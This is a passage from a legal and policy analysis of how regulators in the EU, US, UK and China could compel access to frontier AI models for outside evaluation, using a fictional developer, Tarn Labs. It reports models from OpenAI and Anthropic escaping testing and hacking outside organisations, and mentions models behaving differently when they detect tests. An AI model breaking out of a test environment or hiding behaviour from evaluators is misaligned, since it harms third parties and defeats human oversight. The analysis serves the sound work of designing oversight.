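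The European Commission says the rules on models apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. A developer from outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 92 lets the Commission deal with that representative.

The Commission's right to enter premises stops at the EU's borders. If Tarn keeps its weights in a data centre in Texas, European officials cannot go there and take them, and no American statute obliges Tarn to let them in. If Tarn refuses, the officials can only threaten its income in Europe. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, advises American developers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. That might suit a small company, but the largest developers would be giving up one of the world's richest markets, so the threat is probably enough to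 make them cooperate in most cases.

The European Commission's leverage would be weakest in the cases where an evaluation mattered most, because a company that expected one to reveal something ruinous might prefer to leave Europe. The Commission would then lose its main leverage over the company without learning anything about the model.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Act is clearest about models on sale, but developers also use models that they have not released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. How the Act applies to unreleased models became a more pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own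 report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the attack was a research model that the company used only internally.

Companies can reasonably argue that the Act does not cover such models. The Act exempts models and systems whose only purpose is scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. Weil's guide concludes that a model for purely internal use is generally outside the Act, unless it is essential for providing a product or service or it affects people's rights.

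Andrš warns companies not to assume that the law exempts whatever they keep in-house. The Act's rules for AI systems cover a company that puts a system into service "for own use in the Union". Pistillo interprets this to mean that a company may test a system freely before its staff start using it, but that the Act applies once they do, unless the system exists only for scientific research. On this reading, a system that helps the legal department would fall under the Act.

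The hardest case is a model that a company uses to develop its next models. This use worries many safety researchers because AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can check it. A developer would call this work scientific research. A regulator could answer that it is a step in making a commercial product, and that a model which writes much of the product's code is essential to that product. If the developer's view prevailed, the research exemption would cover some of the most dangerous work these companies do.

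Where the system is used might also matter. If engineers in Dublin used Tarn's unreleased system, Tarn would be using it in the EU. If only staff in California used it, the phrase "in the Union" would favour the company.

If the company later sells the model, the Commission could ask about what happened before the release, because developers of the most advanced models have to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The dispute is therefore mostly about models that a company never intends to sell.

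### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic may lead to the first real test of these powers. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October 2026 the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks affected any organisations in the EU.

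On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so it had not yet used Article 92 to demand access to a model, at least over these incidents. Regulation 2026/1755 lets it demand that access before it opens a formal investigation.

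Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers have disputed whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Both happened during testing, which may bring them under the research exemption. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Commission has the better argument if it concentrates on the consequences, because a test that ends with a break-in at another company affects outsiders who never agreed to take part, and it is hard to see why a research exemption should protect that. But the exemption is worded around what the company was doing and barely addresses who was harmed.

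### Voluntary testing and an export order in the United States

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 92. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A developer could decline to take part without breaking the law, and no court could order it to hand over a model.

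The same article reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department took the much more forceful step of using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Courts can enforce export controls with heavy fines and prison. But these controls govern who may receive a technology, and do not entitle an evaluator to examine it.

The June order may still have made testing less voluntary. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to agree when the government asks to test a model. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Lawfare article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Such a system can work quickly, but no statute specifies what officials may ask the company for, how long they may take or who will protect its secrets.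 The nuclear Act of 2006 settles at least some of these points before inspectors arrive.

Export controls could also hinder foreign evaluators. If the Commerce Department restricted a model that the European Commission wanted to examine, the developer might need American permission to share the weights, and obeying either jurisdiction's law could expose it to penalties in the other.

### The September accord

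On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to prevent their systems from hacking others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

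The accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has much weaker legal status. It keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

The original text had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

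| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Set out a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

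Stan points out that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then take as long as it liked over the audit.

If a company hired no auditor, the government could not sue it for breaking the accord. A consumer protection agency might argue that the broken public promise had misled customers, but that would punish the company without getting an auditor in. If the company did hire an auditor, a court could enforce their contract, but normally only the company or the auditor could ask it to. The auditor would have only the access the company had agreed to give, and the company could refuse to renew the contract after an unwelcome report.

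The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Several bills in Congress would also create binding duties.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Less than two weeks before the accord, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes the research group METR, published an open letter setting out what outside evaluators would need from such an arrangement. The forum was responding to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had said they would welcome independent evaluators inside their companies with the same access as employees. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

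The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports the letter's conditions. Embedded evaluators should be able to use the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors, speak directly to the board, publish their findings and work without fear of retaliation. Each company should also admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

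The letter asks for roughly the same access that Regulation 2026/1755 already allows the European Commission to demand. The two differ more on secrecy. Experts working for the Commission must keep confidential information secret and report to a public authority that can act on it. Embedded evaluators would have no such authority behind them, so they would pressure the company mainly by publishing what they find. That explains why the letter insists on publication, but publication also gives the company a reason to limit what evaluators see.

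The letter's demand for protection from retaliation points to the arrangement's main weakness, which is that a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, perhaps just when they find something serious. In Britain, a site's owner cannot withdraw IAEA inspectors' right to be there, because that right comes from a statute.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Unlike the EU's Act, it expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, as Pistillo notes.

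California's SB 53 gives outside evaluators no right of access to AI developers. A developer has to explain in its plan how it uses third parties to assess risks and, when it releases a new model, say how far they were involved. A company that used them very little could comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can sue over a missing or false report for up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let the attorney general send in an evaluator.

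*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind the law. Because companies know most about their own technology, the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. These checks are hard to do well on documents the companies wrote themselves. The report acknowledges that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation.

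SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act also relies on companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. They must report an incident within 72 hours. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not require an outside audit or give evaluators a right to test a model.

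Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. A state that wants more than disclosure can require developers to hire an auditor, and a court could enforce that requirement. But unless the statute also lists what the company must show the auditor, the auditor's access will depend on the contract, as it does under the White House accord.

### Britain tests by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that began work in 2023, tests advanced models from the leading developers, sometimes before release. The companies take part voluntarily. No Act of Parliament lets the institute demand a model, enter a developer's office or penalise a refusal. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose goodwill, and perhaps useful advice about its model's weaknesses, but would not break the law.

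Parliament could give the institute a right of entry like that of IAEA inspectors without facing the constitutional limits that bind the US Congress. But most frontier developers have their headquarters and data centres in the United States, so a British right of entry would cover little more than their London offices.

Access by agreement has some advantages. A company may be more willing to switch off its safeguards for testers, or to explain an odd result, if it does not expect the testers to fine it. But the institute has to keep the companies' goodwill, which could make it cautious about what it asks for and publishes.

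### China's rules serve its own authorities

Article 19 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, requires companies to cooperate when the authorities inspect their services. Companies must explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and provide any technical support that officials need. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

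The measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology but do not offer it to the public there, so they exclude in-house models more clearly than the EU's Act does.

These rules do not give foreign or international evaluators access, and another Chinese law could block it. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, an organisation in China may not give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the government's approval. If the European Commission asked a Chinese developer for the weights of a model it sells in Europe, the company might need Beijing's approval to provide them.

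## What access would the AI bills in the US Congress require?

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to admit outside evaluators, but its members had proposed at least six. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the Secure AI Act would make developers hand their models to a government agency. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on private auditors, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The sixth proposal, which a senator blocked in September, would have given a new AI Safety Board access.

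### Handing over the model

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of these bills in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, supply whatever the testing requires, which may include code, training data and model weights. The duty begins when a company takes steps to start training, so it also covers models the company never releases.

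A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not lawfully release the system. If it cooperated, it could release a model even if the model did badly in the tests. The department would send the company a report on the risks and use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. The department would also have to draw up options for controlling superintelligent AI, including "potential nationalization".

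Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a narrower duty in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. That access would include the weights and the software needed to run them. The duty applies only before a release, so a developer could keep using an unreleased model internally without giving the NSA access.

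Warner's bill covers models that are, or could become, very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It sets no computing threshold. A new board would develop tests to identify these models, but until it did, a developer might not know whether its model was covered.

The fine would be at least $100,000 a day, but the government would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A developer that released a model without showing it to the NSA could therefore sell it until officials noticed, then comply within the seven days and pay no fine. The NSA could not block a release and would only offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore.

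Both minimum fines are small for a large company. Tarn Labs, the fictional developer that earns €20 billion a year, takes in about €55 million a day. A fine of $1 million would cost it less than 2 per cent of a day's revenue, and $100,000 less than 0.2 per cent. A court might impose much more, since neither bill sets a maximum, but neither includes rules for choosing the amount.

The AI Safety Board bill would have allowed 45 days of access, more than twice as long as Warner's bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked it in September 2026. Warner promised to keep pushing for one of his AI safety bills after a Republican objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026).

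### What the government could learn from a copy

An agency with its own copy of the weights could test a model without the developer watching, so it could use classified knowledge about weapons or computer networks that it would never show a company. It could also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which would show what someone who stole the model could do with it.

Rare behaviour is harder to find. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it happens once in 100,000 tasks, testers who ran 10,000 tasks would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and they would need about 300,000 tasks to reach 95 per cent. But if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would happen about ten times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way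 in tests as in real use, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

A copy of the model would not show officials how the developer uses it, whether staff ignored a warning, or whether a more dangerous, undisclosed model exists. The developer might also hand over one version and sell another. Officials could catch this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, but they would need access to the company's servers to fingerprint the version it sells. Neither bill expressly provides for that check.

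The government could also run short of time to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar proposal, which would let developers release a model if the government had not finished testing it by a deadline. It argues that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. The same applies to Warner's 21 days, particularly if several companies release models in the same month.

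### Hiring an auditor

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated it for months. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support it. The two representatives introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

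The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two kinds of audit. The first applies to developers that, over the past three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. The auditor would not have to judge whether the plan itself was any good.

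The second kind addresses that weakness, but covers only developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months and would also examine models that the developer uses only internally.

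Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The verifier would therefore have to weigh benefits such as medical advances against a small chance of disaster. That judgement is partly political, and it is odd to leave it to a private company.

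Suppose Tarn is large enough to need a verifier and hires a fictional one called Hale Assurance, which asks for the safety team's messages about an unreleased model. Tarn must promptly provide any records, systems and staff that are "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. Tarn can require confidentiality and impose security measures, but they must be narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. If Tarn materially limits what Hale sees, Hale must describe the limits in its report.

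Hale sends that report to Tarn and the Commerce Department at the same time, so Tarn cannot ask for changes before the government sees it. The next steps have deadlines:

| Time after the report | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 14 days | Tarn tells Hale how it will fix the problems |
| 7 days after Tarn's reply | Hale gives its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate |
| 30 days | Tarn sends the department its response and Hale's opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

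Hale must alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, which the verifier has no power to do itself.

Refusing Hale access could cost Tarn up to $1 million for each violation, and each day of refusal counts as a separate violation. The attorney general can also ask a court to order Tarn to comply. For a rich company, the order matters more than the fine, because defying it would be contempt of court.

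### How independent would the auditors be?

A verifier working inside a company for many months could notice things that no test of a model would reveal. It could compare a safety team's warnings with what managers did next, or find that engineers had given a model more computer access than the company's plan allowed. But it would depend on the company's records to know where to look, so a team could hide a project by keeping it out of those records.

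The developer would also choose and pay the verifier. A verifier might soften its criticism to keep a client, and a developer that disliked one report could look for a friendlier firm. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making independence from the AI industry a condition of the licence. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over disasters, so the threat of losing their licences matters more.

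Nobody knows whether enough qualified firms would apply. The duty to hire a verifier would start no sooner than a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. In its comments on the similar proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. This argument deserves serious consideration because, in a market with five clients, each verifier would depend heavily on the one it had. However, the government would have to compete with those same companies for staff.

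Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which also uses private evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

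### A licence for each model

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations rather than government testers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can usually keep selling a model while it argues with its verifier, and the government has to act to stop the sales. If a developer needs a licence before release, it loses sales until it satisfies the regulator, so it has a strong reason to show the evaluators what they ask for. But a licence for release gives less leverage over a model that the developer wants to keep for its own use.

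In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for a law requiring them.

### Officials inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would go further by embedding government evaluators, who would test models before a company released them or began using them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three newest proposals.

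The secretary of commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, the government would need to see how the company does its research as well as the finished model, which is a good reason to have evaluators on site.

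The NRC already keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. An inspector who is there every week learns what normal work looks like and may notice when it changes. At Tarn, a resident evaluator could ask why a project had suddenly received half the company's computers, months before there was a model to test. Staff with concerns would also know whom to talk to.

Resident evaluators would still miss a lot. Thousands of AI agents can produce more records in a day than a small team could read in a year, so the evaluators would need software, and perhaps AI models they trusted, to search them. A company might move a sensitive project to an office without an evaluator. Evaluators who spend years beside the same engineers can come to share the engineers' assumptions, or hope to work for the company later. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but they would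 know each company less well.

The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the act's biggest problem.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US tech policy roundup* (2026). Some of the bills would have given outsiders a much better chance of preventing the attack than others.

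Warner's bill would not have applied to the internal model that took part, because OpenAI had not released it. The Energy Department could have demanded its weights under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, but only if officials knew about the model and asked in time. Tests on a government copy might have shown that the model could break into other systems, but not that OpenAI was about to run it without safeguards.

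Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier might have reviewed OpenAI's testing rules and found them too weak. Otherwise, the government would have heard about the attack afterwards, because developers must report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

A resident evaluator would have had the best chance of objecting beforehand, if someone had told them about the plan. But the SAFE AI Act's requirement to test models before internal use might not have been enough, because the test itself caused the harm. Evaluators would also need some authority over how companies run dangerous tests.

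### Consent, secrets and foreigners

Unlike the 2006 nuclear Act, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill doesn't mention consent or warrants. Neither do the access provisions of Warner's bill or the audit provisions of the July FRONTIER Act. A developer that refused access would immediately break these laws, which raises constitutional doubts. The FRONTIER Act at least requires the attorney general to go to court to collect a penalty, so the developer could argue its case to a judge before paying.

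The bills also differ in how well they protect secrets. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing but has no rules on trade secrets, even though the government could end up holding every frontier developer's weights. A foreign spy could then steal them all by breaking into one department. Warner's bill restricts what outside researchers can publish about models they test at the NSA. The FRONTIER Act offers more protection, since the weights can stay at the company. Under the Act, an annual auditor may also have to read documents on the premises without taking notes, and the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get a verifier's reports from the government.

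None of those access provisions creates a role for foreign governments or an international body. Under Warner's bill, members of the new board would need a top secret clearance, which would exclude most foreigners. By contrast, the July FRONTIER Act's licensing rules for verifiers have no nationality requirement, so a British or Japanese testing organisation could apply for a licence, but a developer would then have to hire it. It would get access as the developer's contractor and answer to the US Commerce Department, whereas an IAEA inspector reports to an organisation that many countries control.

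### Who supports the bills, and who objects

Supporters of mandatory access argue that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other firms. Maloy argues more modestly that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a model is widely used. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, so audits must be compulsory and independent (ARI, 2026).

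Obernolte wants oversight that does not undermine American innovation, and his cosponsor Scott Franklin stressed that the FRONTIER Act covers only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). This narrow coverage is a fair defence of the Act's cost, since a developer that spends $10 billion can afford an auditor. But a smaller company could train a dangerous model without hiring a verifier.

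Much of the opposition has been about state laws rather than access. One statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the original discussion draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" because it would block responsible state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws in a September draft that would have let the government block unsafe models. But Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three newest proposals overrides stronger state laws. That removes one objection, but the bills may lose some Republican support because a single national standard was part of what Obernolte offered companies.

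### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Who gets access | When | Cost of refusing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | On request, from the start of training | At least $1 million a day; no lawful release | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025; not enacted |
| Secure AI Act | NSA | At least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days to comply | Sent to a Senate committee in July 2026; not enacted |
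| AI Safety Board bill | A new board | For 45 days | | Blocked in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Auditors and licensed verifiers hired by the developer | Every year for audits; at least every six months for verifiers' reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day; court order | Introduced in July 2026; Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Before release | No approval to release | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |
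| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before release or internal use | Civil penalties; the government can block release | Discussion draft |

The American Institute of Physics's record of Warner's bill, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, listed no cosponsors. The FRONTIER Act started with five cosponsors, but its revised version has lost its main Republican supporter. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new bill. The revision contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, so it would still depend heavily on the verifiers' judgement.

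Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then published principles that included mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress that month, which should help the sponsors get hearings and votes. But President Trump opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so its supporters would need votes from many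 Republicans besides Maloy.

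## Could the US Constitution block compulsory AI inspections?

If Congress passed one of these bills, a developer could challenge it on three constitutional grounds. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the First limits laws that force people to speak. None of these is likely to defeat a law that lets a judge review each demand and protects the developer's secrets, but they make some kinds of access much harder to require than others.

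### Five kinds of access

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, gives the usual test for a search. The government must have intruded on something that a person reasonably expects to keep private.

An official who buys a subscription to Tarn Labs' chatbot and tests it from a government office is almost certainly not conducting a search, because Tarn, the fictional California developer, has opened the chatbot to anyone who pays. But if the government ordered Tarn to let officials query an unreleased model, or a released one with its safeguards off, a court would probably call this a search of the company's property, because Tarn keeps those versions private. The search should be lawful if the order names the model and the purpose of the tests, and if Tarn can contest it before a judge.

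The Fourth Amendment protects "papers", so reading internal records is plainly a search. The government can usually get them with a subpoena that is specific, relevant and not too burdensome. A request for the safety team's reports on one model would easily meet that standard, but a request for every message on Tarn's servers might not. The broader request would also affect employees and customers, who have their own privacy interests. Hans warns that technology companies already give regulators more data about individuals than ever in the name of oversight.

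Copying the weights is a search of Tarn's computers, and possibly a seizure too. Judges have disagreed about whether copying a file seizes it, because the owner still has the original. A warrant or a reviewable order could authorise the copy in either case, but a judge might ask why officials could not test the model on Tarn's own machines. The larger problem is the copy's value, which makes this mainly a dispute about property.

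An official with a desk in Tarn's office would be conducting a search whenever they looked around the non-public parts of the building. A warrant is poorly suited to this because it normally authorises one visit to look for particular things. The Liberty Justice Center's brief in *Thompson v. Wilson*, a case about compulsory GPS tracking of lobster boats, argues that constant surveillance is a serious intrusion even in a regulated trade. Tarn would make the same argument about a resident evaluator. The government's best answer would be a licence that Tarn needed anyway, with terms that specify where the evaluator may go and what they may examine.

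Inspecting a data centre can affect the developer, the company that owns the building and other customers whose data is on the same machines. A warrant to search Tarn's servers does not authorise inspectors to open a hospital's files on the next rack.

Using a private verifier would probably not avoid the Fourth Amendment. According to Lu, some federal appeals courts ask whether the government compelled the private party to search. Others, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ask whether the government knew about the search and whether the searcher meant to help the government. Hale Assurance, the fictional verifier, would examine Tarn because a statute required the examination, and would send its report to the Commerce Department. Hale could say it was only working for its fee, but a private motive does not always exempt a search from the Fourth Amendment.

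### Is AI development a closely regulated industry?

If AI development counts as a closely regulated industry, the government might be able to inspect developers without a warrant. The Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses*, published by a law firm that campaigns against such inspections, accepts that the few industries the Supreme Court has put in this category generally threaten life and limb or have long been closely supervised. After the Hugging Face attack, the government could make a serious case that frontier AI is dangerous. It could also cite the Court's remark that nuclear power should not escape inspection merely because it was new.

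The number of AI laws also supports the argument that compulsory inspections are constitutional. In a case about a Kansas dog kennel, a federal appeals court listed the relevant factors, including how extensive the rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar ones and how great the threat is (Animal Legal & Historical Center). California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all regulate frontier developers.

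But most of the American laws require developers to publish documents, not to admit inspectors. The same list of factors includes a history of warrantless inspections, which AI lacks. No developer needs a federal licence to train a model. The Ninth Circuit's test is whether an owner "cannot help but be aware that his property will be subject to periodic inspections", according to a 2021 case quoted by Alexi, a legal research service. Tarn could truthfully say that no American inspector had ever visited it.

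The kennel case also shows that judges can be cautious. Kansas licensed the business and required it to open its premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, but the Tenth Circuit (2024) would not assume that the trade was closely regulated and sent the case back to a lower court to decide.

Companies would fight hard on this point. In a brief supporting a chauffeur service in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a trial judge read the exception too broadly. Google, now a frontier AI developer, told the Supreme Court in *Patel* that inspecting a hotel's guest register was a search and that a judge should generally review such a demand first.

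For now, the developers have the better argument. Their argument would weaken if Congress required licences and regular inspections, since any company that stayed in the business would then expect them. But Congress would be unwise to rely on that expectation in the first inspection law, because the law itself would be the main evidence that the industry was closely regulated.

### Why a warrant procedure makes the question less important

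A statute that provides for warrants would meet the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement whether or not courts treat AI as a closely regulated industry. The government needs warrants to inspect an ordinary industry, and if courts decide that AI is closely regulated, the only drawback is that officials will have done the extra work of getting warrants they didn't need.

Warrants for AI inspections should also be easier to get than in the nuclear system, where it is hard to draw up a neutral plan for choosing sites. With about five frontier developers, the plan could be to inspect all of them every six months.

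For records and model access, a subpoena may be simpler, and it would give the developer the opportunity for review that *Patel* requires.

Fines could still undermine the procedure if they build up while the developer waits for a ruling. At $1 million a day, a developer that waited 60 days for a judge to rule would risk $60 million in fines. A court might well decide that this gave the developer no real opportunity for review, so the fines should start only after the developer has lost.

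The government loses some of the element of surprise, which matters because an engineer can delete a log in seconds. But a judge can issue a warrant without telling the developer, and a subpoena can come with a duty to preserve the records while the parties dispute the subpoena.

### Trade secrets in government hands

Tarn's weights would lose much of their value if its competitors had them. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secret law is often the only legal protection AI companies have. Copyright requires a human author, but weights are produced by a mathematical process, and many of the improvements behind a model are too abstract to patent.

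The main precedent is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave the Environmental Protection Agency in order to register pesticides. The law let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but whether the government had taken them depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted the data:

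- Before October 1972, the law promised no secrecy, so Monsanto could not count on any.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect it. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- From October 1978, the law told companies how the agency would use and disclose their data. A company that submitted it anyway, in exchange for a registration, had not lost anything it could reasonably expect to keep.

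If a government laboratory tested Tarn's weights and showed them to nobody, the secret would remain intact and Tarn would have a weak takings claim. The claim would be strong if officials used the weights to help a competitor or published them after promising secrecy. If a hacker stole the weights from the laboratory, the case would be harder to classify, because the government would have been careless but would not have intended to take anything.

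Musser suggests that legislators can reduce the risk by not promising continued secrecy. That may work for test results, but it would be a bad approach for weights, because developers would resist handing them over without such a promise and the government has its own reasons to keep them from spies. It would be better to promise secrecy and accept that breaking the promise may cost the government money.

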